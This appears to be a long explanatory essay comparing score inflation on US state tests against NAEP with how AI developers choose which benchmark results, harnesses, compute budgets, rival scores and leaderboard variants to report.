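Correlations between tests normally rise when researchers compare school averages instead of individual pupils' scores, because chance variation in pupils' scores averages out. This happened with the added tests. But a school's average on the state mathematics test was useless for predicting its average on the other mathematics test, although it closely matched the school's average on the state *reading* test. Schools with more pupils on free or subsidised lunches also did much worse on all the added tests, as they do on most tests, but hardly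 any worse on the state's.

This is roughly what one would expect if some schools drilled hard for the state test and others did not, because a school's average would depend on the drilling as much as on what its pupils knew. But Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from twenty schools in one part of Texas. The sample was small and had not been chosen to represent the state, so they went on to compare the state test with NAEP across all of Texas.

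Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, compared the individual questions on both tests to see whether differences between them could explain the Texas gap. Some obvious differences could not, such as NAEP's including questions with written answers and letting pupils use calculators or rulers on some of the others. Differences in the skills and formats tested did explain why fourth-graders had gained more on the state test, but they did not explain the gap for eighth-graders.

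Jacob's fourth-grade result is a weaker defence of the Texas test than it may seem. Suppose a state test covers a narrow set of skills, and pupils improve at those skills because teachers concentrate on them. The difference in the skills tested then fully explains the gap. But parents who read that mathematics scores have soared will still think their children have become better at mathematics in general.

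### Comparisons across many states

Texas could have been unusual, and researchers may have studied it because its gains were so large. Larger comparisons usually find a smaller gap in the same direction. Reardon and colleagues cite two earlier estimates, both showing that state test scores rose faster than NAEP scores by 0.08 standard deviations every two years. Jacob's estimate covered four states in the 1990s, and Andrew Ho's covered 26 states between 2003 and 2005.

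Their own study, which Ho co-authored, covers reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8 in all 50 states and Washington, D.C., from 2009 to 2024. It compares 628 pairs of two-year changes, excluding the pandemic period, and finds an average gap of 0.051. The table shows how much the gap varied. Changes are in standard deviations, and the last column gives the share of state tests that kept the same scale and cut scores throughout the period.

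| Period | Average change on state tests | Average change on NAEP | Gap | State tests unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2011 | +0.094 | +0.026 | 0.068 | 75.5% |
| 2011–2013 | +0.043 | +0.033 | 0.009 | 75.0% |
| 2013–2015 | +0.053 | −0.033 | 0.086 | 16.7% |
| 2015–2017 | +0.023 | −0.013 | 0.036 | 68.6% |
| 2017–2019 | +0.019 | −0.035 | 0.055 | 54.9% |
| 2019–2022 | −0.162 | −0.143 | −0.019 | 78.4% |
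| 2022–2024 | +0.044 | −0.006 | 0.049 | 76.5% |

Even a gap of 0.05 was enough to reverse the direction of the result in four of these seven periods. State tests showed pupils improving while NAEP showed them getting slightly worse. The gap was larger in reading than in mathematics. From 2015 onwards, it was about 0.06 in reading in both grades, compared with 0.03 in fourth-grade and 0.04 in eighth-grade mathematics.

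The evidence is mixed. *Comparing Changes in Achievement*, a chapter of a federal report on mathematics results up to 2003, found larger gains on NAEP than on state tests. It compared the same schools on both tests and applied each state's own passing standard to NAEP. Between 2000 and 2003, the share of fourth-graders in 24 states who met the standard rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points on the state test and 9.9 points on NAEP. In eighth grade the difference was too small to be significant, and in reading the state tests showed larger gains.

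Oklahoma accounts for some of the fourth-grade result. The share of its pupils who met the standard fell from 85.8% to 69.3% on the state test but rose from 85.9% to 90.3% on NAEP. Since the NAEP results improved, an unrecorded change in the state test or its marking seems more likely than a real decline in pupils' mathematics. Without Oklahoma, the averages would be closer, at 8.0 and 10.2. NAEP gains were significantly larger than state-test gains in 11 of the 24 states and significantly smaller in only three.

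In 2010 the Center on Education Policy, a research group in Washington, examined 23 states with comparable results for 2005 to 2009 and concluded that state tests and NAEP agreed more than people usually acknowledged. According to Education Week, both tests showed progress in 67% of the states in fourth-grade reading, 76% in eighth-grade reading, 79% in fourth-grade mathematics and 90% in eighth-grade mathematics. Jack Jennings, the Center's president, said the findings affirmed the general trend in state scores.

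Ho objected that the agreement meant very little. By his count, the two tests moved in the same direction in 78% of cases, when chance alone would have produced about 76%. Chance agreement can be that high when most states improve on each test. In eighth-grade reading, for example, 20 of 21 states improved on their own test and 17 of 21 improved on NAEP. If the two results were unrelated, both would still have risen in about 77% of states (20/21 × 17/21). The Center reported that both rose in 76%.

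Ho was right about the arithmetic, and the Center's own findings also support him. Gains were usually far larger on the state tests than on NAEP, and the states that gained most on their own tests were often not the ones that gained most on NAEP.

### What a gap shows about one state

Suppose that over two years a state gains 0.10 standard deviations on its own test and 0.02 on NAEP. Its gap of 0.08 is 0.03 larger than the average state's, which is about 0.05. A newspaper might report that the state has inflated its scores more than most.

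NAEP is not precise enough to support that headline. It tests a sample of schools, and a different sample would have given a slightly different average in each year. Reardon and colleagues estimate that the typical error in one state's two-year NAEP change is 0.047, which is larger than the 0.03 in question. It is also larger than the real differences between states, since a state's true change is typically within about 0.04 of the average. They therefore estimate the reliability of NAEP's two-year changes at only 0.45, which means that 45% of the variation in states' measured changes reflects real differences and the rest is noise.

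The state test has errors too, even though nearly every pupil takes it. A state writes new questions each year and has to work out whether the new test is harder than the old one, usually by repeating some of the old questions. If those few questions are unrepresentative, the state's average will be slightly wrong, however many pupils there are. Reardon and colleagues use the term "linking error" for the combination of this error and a smaller one from sorting pupils into a few score bands.

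States do not publish its size, so the researchers estimated it indirectly. Within a state, two-year changes differ more from grade to grade on the state test than they do on NAEP, and they attributed the excess to linking error. Its variance (the square of the typical error) came out at 0.003 to 0.004. Adding the variance of the NAEP error gives the typical error of the gap:

√(0.047² + 0.003) ≈ 0.072, or √(0.047² + 0.004) ≈ 0.079

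The state's excess of 0.03 is less than half of this. With the smaller error, the 95% range for the excess is about −0.11 to +0.17, so the state may well have inflated its scores less than average. Its gap would have to be nearly 0.20 for chance to be an unlikely explanation of its difference from other states.

Subtracting the average also means the comparison shows only whether a state is unusual. If every state inflated its scores by 0.05, the inflation would not show up in any state's result.

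Linking error also affects how closely the two tests seem to agree. Ignoring it gives an estimated correlation of 0.58 between true changes on state tests and on NAEP. Accounting for it raises that estimate to between 0.74 and 0.83, and lowers the estimated reliability of state-test changes from an implausible 0.99 to between 0.49 and 0.61. States that really improve on one test therefore tend to improve on the other, even though state-test results look better on average.

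This makes it possible to combine the two. Reardon and colleagues predict a state's NAEP change from its state-test change by shrinking the latter heavily towards the average. With their figures for recent years, the prediction is roughly:

predicted NAEP change = −0.018 + 0.26 × (state-test change − 0.029)

For the state in the example, a gain of 0.10 on its own test predicts almost no change on NAEP. Combining this prediction with the measured NAEP gain of 0.02 gives a best estimate of about 0.01, with a typical error of 0.027 instead of the 0.047 from NAEP alone. A biased test can therefore make the estimate more accurate, as long as somebody has measured the bias.

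Waiting longer would also help. If the average gap of 0.05 kept growing at the same rate, it would reach 0.25 after ten years, while the NAEP error would stay about the same because it depends only on the first and last samples. Linking errors would accumulate, but more slowly than the gap, because some would cancel out.

But state tests rarely last that long. If changes came at random, at the average rate of about 36% per NAEP round, only about one test in nine would survive five rounds in a row. Each new test restarts the comparison. In theory, scores inflate fastest in the early years of a new test, while teachers are learning what is on it, so a state that changes tests often can end up with a series of short, steep rises that can't be combined into one trend.

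An unnoticed change of test is worse, because it can look like inflation. Reardon and colleagues therefore rechecked every case where results on the two tests differed by more than 0.15 standard deviations. To avoid finding only what they expected, they mixed in cases with small differences and checked the records without knowing which were which. They found a few overlooked changes of test, all in cases with large differences.

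### Other explanations for the gap

Even a gap too large to be chance could have a cause other than inflation. Officials usually argue that their test matches what the state's schools teach and NAEP does not. This is sometimes true, and Jacob's fourth-grade findings show that content can matter a great deal. Klein and colleagues doubted this explanation for Texas, asking how different reading and mathematics could be there from the rest of the country.

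Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, objected more generally that matching a test to the state's standards does not protect its scores from inflation. Even if every question matches the standards, a test that asks about rectangles every year and never about triangles lets teachers raise scores by teaching rectangles at the expense of triangles. Test scores alone can't distinguish this inflation from a harmless difference in content, because they don't show what teachers stopped teaching.

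Motivation is another possible cause. Pupils gain nothing from a good NAEP result and may not try very hard. Klein and colleagues replied that low effort should be much the same from year to year, so it would lower NAEP scores without affecting the gains. That reply works if effort on the state test is steady too. But if a state begins to require a pass for graduation, its pupils may try harder every year on that test alone, and the gap will grow without any drilling. *Comparing Changes in Achievement* lists changes in motivation among its possible explanations, along with changes in the help each test allows pupils with disabilities and differences in the time of year the tests are given.

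These explanations account for small gaps better than large ones. A shift in effort or content could plausibly produce an average gap of 0.05. It is a much less convincing explanation for Texas, where reading gains on the state test were more than twice those on NAEP, the racial gap moved in opposite directions on the two tests, and the eighth-grade mathematics results remained unexplained after Jacob compared the questions.

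### Can a state influence its NAEP result?

A state can raise its NAEP average fairly directly by testing fewer of its weakest pupils. NAEP lets schools exclude some pupils with disabilities or limited English. According to an analysis by Wise, published by NCES, excluded pupils made up 3.9% of Kentucky's weighted fourth-grade reading sample in 1994 and 8.9% in 1998. Over the same period, the state's average rose from 211.6 to 217.5. That gain of 5.9 points had a standard error of 2.1, so it was statistically significant before any adjustment for the added exclusions.

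If the additional 5% of pupils excluded in 1998 had taken the test and scored 40 points below the rest, that year's average would have been 2 points lower. The gain would then have been 3.9 points, just short of statistical significance.

Kentucky's own test helped settle the question, because all the state's fourth-graders had taken it in 1998. A researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state test, and concluded that the gain was as large as NCES had first reported (Hoff, 1999, *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*). The state test was useful here even though its own gains were under suspicion, because the comparison depended on how pupils ranked within a single year, which score inflation over time need not change much.

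Texas's NAEP results are open to a similar doubt. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that the state excluded more pupils with disabilities from NAEP during the 1990s while the rest of the country excluded fewer. If so, the state's modest NAEP gains may have been overstated, and the true gap between its own test and NAEP may have been wider than the published one.

### NAEP's position in 2025 and 2026

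NAEP is better protected from states and schools than from the federal government, which runs it and appoints its board. In March 2025 the Education Department laid off most of the staff of the National Center for Education Statistics. That spring the board dropped some planned tests in other subjects but kept reading and mathematics on their two-year schedule, with a round in 2026. Contractors already did most of the work, so the tests could continue with few federal employees, though fewer people were left to supervise them.

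Budget cuts could weaken NAEP's check on states even if no one interfered with the results. If NAEP halved its state samples, the typical error in a state's two-year change would rise from 0.047 to about 0.066 standard deviations. The gap between a state's own results and NAEP's would then have to be even larger before anyone could distinguish inflation from chance.

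## What can an AI developer choose when it reports its own scores?

An AI developer can change what it reports for most of its scores without changing the model. It can run a test again with more computing power, use different questions, compare its model with different rivals, or leave the test out of the announcement. Each published figure may still be accurate. A state that dislikes its NAEP result, by contrast, can't retake the test under easier rules and publish that result instead.

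### Which tests to publish

Selective reporting means publishing favourable results and leaving out others. It is hard to document because outsiders rarely know which tests a developer ran. The best evidence comes from topics that developers once reported on and later dropped.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, read 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They looked for seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, and scored the coverage of each from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result). Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Some of that difference probably comes from how the researchers found the outside studies. They searched for each subject, so the studies they found were bound to cover it, whereas a developer's report had to cover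 a whole model.

Some developers now report less than they once did. Meta published detailed bias tests for its early models, up to Llama 2, but only vague remarks with its latest release. Across the industry, reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Developers had already shown that they could measure these things, so a lack of methods doesn't explain the decline.

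The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that build models. One said that developers often run only evaluations that help product adoption, affect business metrics or are required by regulators. Speaking about environmental impact, another said that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Ten interviews are too few to show how common this attitude is. The study also leaves out the mathematics and programming scores that developers compete on, where they have a stronger reason to publish something.

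### Which questions, in which format

Two organisations can use the same benchmark but test models on different sets of questions. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 programming problems taken from real open-source software. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research institute uses only the 484 that it has validated on its own computers. Leaving out the other 16 for this reason is sensible, but it can still change the score. A model that solved 400 problems, none of them among those 16, would score 80% on the full set and 82.6% on Epoch's.

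A developer can choose the format of the questions, which can affect whether a new model appears better than the last one. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, its safety report included the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find what went wrong in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares these scores with later results from SecureBio, the organisation behind the test. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model must pick out all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

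A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that the new model was no better than the old one at troubleshooting virology experiments, when it was probably much better. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it. But a developer may prefer a *low* score on a test of dangerous knowledge, because a high one can commit it to expensive safeguards. Readers therefore can't correct for self-interest by taking a few points off every score.

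### Harness, computing budget and number of attempts

Most current models can use more or less computing power on a question, and they usually do better with more. When OpenAI announced its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026, it noted that the scores were "the maximum at any effort". Customers who choose a cheaper setting will get weaker performance than the announcement reported.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, describes how much such settings can change a score. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, the benchmark's makers measured Astra at 63% with their standard harness and 99.9% with a more powerful one. On OpenAI's internal version of a cybersecurity test called ExploitBench, the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% in the first version of the announcement and 11.5% in a later one. OpenAI explained that the higher score came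 from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy.

Outside testers have to choose a budget too. In November 2025 Epoch raised its limit on how much text a model could read and write while solving a mathematics problem from 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) to a million, because newer models kept running into the old limit. Epoch recorded the change and retested a selection of strong models. A reader who missed the note could easily have mistaken any gains from the larger budget for progress in mathematics.

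The number of attempts matters because a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. If it succeeds 30% of the time, allowing four attempts and counting any success raises its expected score from 30% to 76%. Both figures are correct, but the lower one is more useful to a customer who needs the first answer to be right, and the higher one to somebody who can easily check four answers.

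A developer could also repeat the whole test and publish the best result. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of up to a few percentage points. If the typical error is 2 points, the best of five runs will on average be about 2.3 points above the model's true score. Anka Reuel, who led the study of social impacts, and Mike Hardy, both at Stanford, said companies could re-run tests quickly and that doing so was good for marketing. Re-running might explain why Astra's coding score rose from 57.7% to 57.9% between two versions of the announcement, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the company ran the test.

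### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

The best-known gap between a developer's score and an outsider's involves several of these choices. In December 2024, OpenAI demonstrated o3, four months before releasing it. One of the tests was FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch built with money from OpenAI. Each problem can take a specialist hours or days. According to Fortune (2025), o3 scored just over 25%, while Epoch scored models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini below 2%.

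OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch published its own results two days later. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* that the released model scored only about 10%. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored higher than o3 on the same test.

The gap arose partly because OpenAI and Epoch tested different models. Wenda Zhou, of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had made the released o3 cheaper to run and more generally useful, according to Candid.Technology. He acknowledged that this could produce different results from the December version. The makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles also found that the released o3 performed significantly worse than the preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

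The testing conditions differed as well. Epoch AI suggests in its notes to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or let the model use more computing power on each problem. Epoch also tested o3 before raising its own limit tenfold.

Finally, OpenAI may have used a different set of problems. An edition from November 2024 had 180 problems, and Epoch later used a private set of 290. This difference alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180 and o3 failed all 110 added problems, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. Chance could shift that by a couple of points, but probably not down to 10%.

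Finding out how much of the remaining gap came from the model rather than the harness and budget would require running both versions of o3 under both sets of conditions, but OpenAI never released the December version. Epoch had found a similar gap with the smaller o3-mini. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch's comment at the time: "We lack full insight into their methods."

The December score may well have been accurate for the model OpenAI tested. But people who bought access to o3 in April got a different model, and they had only the December score to judge it by until Epoch tested the released version.

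### Which rival scores to print

Announcements usually compare a new model's scores with its competitors' scores, so a company can also make its lead look larger by choosing which competitor scores to use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites a complaint that some developers compare their models with outdated scores from rivals.

The Astra announcement is an unusually well-recorded case, because the Internet Archive saved several copies of the page on the day of the launch. Forlini compared them with each other and with the page as it stood the next day:

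| Figure in the announcement | First copy, 3 September | Late afternoon, 3 September | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hardest FrontierMath problems | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, same problems | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, same problems | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |

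Astra's mathematics score never changed, but its lead over Fable 5.1 grew from about 10 points to nearly 20, then shrank to about 15. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the hardest tier has 43 problems, two of them public. Every mathematics score in the table matches a whole number of correct answers out of the other 41. The lead grew because Fable 5.1's score fell from 87.8% to 78%, so it reflects a difference of only four problems.

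OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the figures would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. Some of the changes support this. The two Anthropic models in a comparison on medical questions gained 1.5 and 1.9 points, and Sol's ExploitBench score rose, which made Astra's improvement over it look smaller. A company that only wanted to make its new model look good would not have made either change. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said late changes are common because developers are still adjusting the model and the test settings in the last days before a launch.

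Still, readers couldn't tell from the page what had changed or why. When Epoch corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems in June 2026, it gave the revised benchmark a new version number, kept the old results online and counted the problems it had corrected and removed. Chen would like developers to also state what changed in a test whenever they revise a score.

### When to drop a benchmark

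A developer can also stop using a benchmark. OpenAI did this with two programming tests in 2026. The first was SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had produced in 2024 from an older benchmark. Experts reviewed 1,699 problems, with three reviewing each one, and kept 500 that seemed fair. In each problem, the model has to fix a fault in a program, and automatic tests check whether the fix works.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark. The first is that many of the automatic tests were wrong. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI asked whether the remaining problems were hard or broken. It took the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six software engineers examine each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the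 problems. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the instructions, so a correct solution failed if it used any other name.

That 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, and it comes to about 82 of the 500. If none of the 82 could be solved, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the best model's 80.9%. Because OpenAI chose problems that o3 had failed, it was mainly looking for tests that were too strict. Tests that accept bad solutions would be more likely to be among the problems that o3 had passed.

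The second reason is contamination, which means that models had seen the problems and solutions during training. OpenAI noticed that its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning drew on release notes that described the relevant change to the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. Each could reproduce either the original fix or exact wording from the problem for some tasks. Gemini reproduced both after GPT-5 gave it only a task's identification number.

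OpenAI's reasons for no longer using SWE-bench Verified seem good. It found fault with both its own model and the benchmark, which it had made itself, and Epoch also rates the benchmark as flawed.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It had found some contamination there too, but much less, and no model could reproduce a complete solution from memory. OpenAI later reported that the best score on Pro's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After a further review, it withdrew its recommendation within the year. Like its predecessor, Pro takes its problems from the history of existing software, some of it public. Such a fast rise could come from better programming, contamination or both, and the score alone can't show which.

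Even when its reasons are sound, a developer that changes benchmarks has to start its record of progress again, like a state that replaces its test. The developer also chooses when to switch. Nothing in OpenAI's explanation suggests that it dropped the benchmark because a rival was ahead, but a company that was behind on a flawed benchmark would have a stronger motive to look for the flaws than one that was ahead.

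OpenAI recommends privately written tests as a longer-term answer to contamination and says it will invest in more of them. Secret questions are less likely to leak into training data, but if the developer wrote them, outsiders can't inspect them for errors or use them to check its scores.

### What surveys of published scores show

Individual cases like o3 may attract attention because they are unusual. Reuel and colleagues' *Evaluation Cards*, the database of about 102,000 results, gives a wider view, but for nearly all of its model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation reported results. Several organisations had scored the same model with the same metric in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than the database's 5% threshold in 94 of them (51.9%).

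The published results do not break the disagreements down by direction, so they don't show that developers exaggerate half the time, or even that developers' scores tend to be higher than outsiders'. Some of the largest gaps are between outside sources. GPT-5's scores on the MATH-500 benchmark range from 84.7%, reported by the website LLM Stats, to 98.9%, reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

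Some disagreements may also come from errors in the database. Its software has to match names that refer to the same benchmark, and in a check of 200 names it was right only 77.4% of the time. Two outside organisations reported scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2 on the same test, but Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and they may have tested different ones. The threshold also doesn't account for chance, which can easily produce a gap of 5% on a short test. The 51.9% figure is therefore better evidence that published scores are hard to compare than that anyone is cheating.

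Missing details are easier to find than bias, because finding them only requires reading the reports. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, campaign groups and AI companies, then drew up STREAM, a list of 28 things a developer should disclose about tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Reed and colleagues, who had all helped to write the list, then applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

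Of the 23 items in the summary, 16 were met at least partly by at least one of the three reports, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, fully described how the testers had prompted the model, or stated what result would have changed the company's conclusion about the risk. Anthropic, for instance, used a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers of its report could not tell whether answering them required simple facts or complicated plans.

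An omission can also change how a result looks. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests, and readers could see that it did somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly level with them on the others, although the humans took a harder version of one of the six. A policymaker who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon would probably find the comparison with experts more useful than the comparison with earlier models.

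The three reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025, so most others at the time probably disclosed less. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving, and three reports from one season can't show what developers disclose now.

### Should readers treat silence as bad news?

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an argument that selective reporting should break down. Suppose every developer has run a certain test, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and no developer can lie about its score. If nobody publishes, readers will assume that each model scored about 50, so every developer with a higher score gains by publishing. Readers then work out that the unpublished scores average about 25, so developers with scores above 25 publish too. This continues until only the developer of the worst model has nothing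 to gain by publishing.

The argument needs readers who know that the test took place. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that it breaks down if a silent company may simply have no result. Let p be the probability that a developer ran the test, and t the score below which it keeps quiet. A silent developer either never ran the test, in which case its model would have scored 50 on average, or ran it and got less than t, with an average of t/2. Readers who understand this will expect a silent developer's model to have a score of

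[(1 − p) × 50 + p × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × (t/100)]

A developer that scored exactly t should gain nothing by choosing to report or stay silent, so this expression must equal t. If half of all developers run the test, t is about 41. Developers that scored lower stay silent, and readers reasonably assume that their models would score about 41. A model that scored 5 can therefore seem only slightly below average. If readers know that 90% of developers run the test, t falls to 24, so developers can hide fewer low scores but can still hide some.

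With AI benchmarks, p is usually low or unknown. The Evaluation Cards database covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks but has results for only 1.4% of the possible pairings. A missing score usually means only that nobody ran the test or that the database didn't collect the result. The argument works better for a few famous benchmarks that every major developer is expected to run. Even then, a developer can publish its score with a generous harness and omit its score with a modest one, and readers may not know that the second score exists.

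*Strategic Disclosure* (2015), by Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith, examined a setting with better-informed readers. It looked at which rankings 240 business schools displayed on their websites. The top schools were the least likely to display their rankings and the middling schools the most likely, so a missing ranking was not simply a sign of a poor one. Schools that did poorly in the U.S. News ranking were more likely to display a certification from the Princeton Review, a company that publishes college guides.

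Luca and Smith interpret the top schools' silence about their rankings as a sign of confidence, since a famous school doesn't need to tell applicants that it is good. This explanation depends on applicants already knowing a lot about the school. The rankings were also public, so applicants could look up whatever a school had left off its website. The business schools show that leaving out a result can mislead people even when they can check it, and customers usually can't check the results of a test that OpenAI or Google ran privately and never published.

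### Why developers test their own models

Developers have good reasons to run tests themselves. They need results while a model is still in training, long before outsiders could have access, and again after each change. Chen's remarks about launches suggest that an outside tester who starts a week early may measure a version that nobody will use.

The developer also tends to know best how to get good work out of its model. An outsider with a poorly built test harness will underestimate what the model can do. That is unfair to the company, and when the test measures dangerous abilities, it also puts everyone else at risk. Some facts are available only to the developer, such as how much electricity it used for training and how much it paid people to label the data.

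A developer can also have good reasons to keep some details of a test secret. McCaslin and colleagues accept that details of a test about biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon. Prompting techniques may be commercially valuable, and published questions can end up in the next model's training data. In such cases, they recommend that the developer show the sensitive details to an independent body, which would confirm in the published report that it has seen them.

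These are reasons to test in-house and sometimes to keep the questions secret, but they are much weaker reasons to leave out ordinary facts about a test. Reuel and Hardy pointed out to Forlini that OpenAI's technical report on Astra omits the number of questions in its internal hallucination test, whose result went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Publishing that number would have helped readers judge whether such a change could be noise, without helping a terrorist or a competitor.

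## What does private testing on LMArena do to a model's score?

The leaderboard LMArena takes several of these choices away from developers. Its visitors write the questions and judge the answers, and its staff calculate the scores, so a developer can't pick an easy set of problems or give its own model twenty attempts. But before a release, it can enter many versions of a model under anonymous labels, look at their scores and decide which version to publish.

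Researchers from UC Berkeley and other universities launched the site in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site calls this a battle.

### How votes become a score

LMArena can't rank models by their share of wins, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look too good. Instead it uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each AI model a single score. The gap between two scores determines how often voters should prefer one model to the other:

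P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the scores of the two models. Equal scores give each model a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 100 points gives the higher-scoring one a 64% chance. The site's software looks for the scores that make the actual votes most probable. It can also compare models that have never been paired in a battle. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A is 200 points above C and should win about 76% of their battles.

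This assumes that one number can describe a model's strength and that visitors keep making the same kinds of requests. The second assumption is only roughly true. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that left the battles early keeps a score based mostly on English requests.

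Every score also has a margin of error, since the votes are a sample of what visitors think. LMArena allows for this in its rankings, where models with overlapping ranges can tie. It sometimes corrects for voters' biases too. In May 2026 it began to count votes from battles inserted into ordinary conversations. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered them earlier. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site added a term to its calculation for each bias so that neither would count towards a model's score.

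### How a developer tests a private variant

A private variant is an unreleased version of a model that a developer enters under an anonymous label, such as "sparrow" or "goblin". Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* (2024, amended until mid-2025), the site kept the variant in battles until its score had settled or the developer withdrew it. LMArena then told the developer the score, shared up to 20% of the votes and removed the variant. The leaderboard listed only models that the public could use, so a rejected variant's score never appeared there.

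A developer with ten variants could therefore test all ten and publish only the one that scored highest, which is best-of-N selection with N equal to ten. According to Singh and colleagues, companies usually finish training with several candidates that are good at slightly different things, and real people's votes are a sensible way to choose between them. But if the company then advertises the winner with the score from those same votes, that score will tend to be too high.

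### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million battles and examined 243 models from 42 providers. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, and another worked at the Allen Institute for AI. Both organizations' models compete on the leaderboard, so these researchers were not neutral. Singh and colleagues disclose that several of them had submitted models, and that they began the study because LMArena seemed to show one of Cohere's models to visitors less often than larger companies' models.

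LMArena removes private battles from the data it releases, so the researchers had to find the variants themselves. Between January and March 2025, their software visited the site about 150 times a day and asked the models to identify themselves. On the main leaderboard, 27 private variants identified themselves as Meta's shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Ten others identified themselves as Google's. The researchers found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that work with images. They found none from academic laboratories.

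Models' answers about their own identity are unreliable. Some of LMArena's own experimental systems, which pass requests on to other companies' models, replied that they were ChatGPT. Four of the 27 attributions to Meta rest on only one or two answers. The count of 27 could therefore be too high, but it could also be too low, because the researchers could not identify 14 other variants, some of which may have been Meta's.

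The researchers also tested private variants of their own. In March 2025 they entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling LMArena that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models from other developers ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The first result is what one should expect from chance. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If these are the usual 95% ranges, two identical models will score about 12 points apart on average, and a gap of 17 is not unusual. The 38-point gap between the two larger variants is harder to explain by luck because it is a little over twice its typical error, so voters probably did like one model more than the other. However, the researchers describe these two scores as the highest and lowest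 they obtained, so a typical pair of variants may differ by less than 38 points.

Singh and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how much a company could gain by testing more variants. In the second version of their paper, the summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from 20. These figures can't both come from the same simulation, because testing more variants can't lower the expected best score. The 100-point figure may be left over from the first version, since LMArena criticised a figure of that size in it.

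### What companies can learn from the votes

Private testing also gives a company data. A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every request that LMArena's visitors send to that model. When Cohere's researchers ran three variants instead of one, they collected more than three times as many requests. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data on the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%.

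These requests are useful because visitors repeat themselves. Of the requests Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. Questions repeated far more in the seventeen-year-old test that Washington's schools used in the 1980s, but a developer can learn from the general pattern of requests even if the exact questions change.

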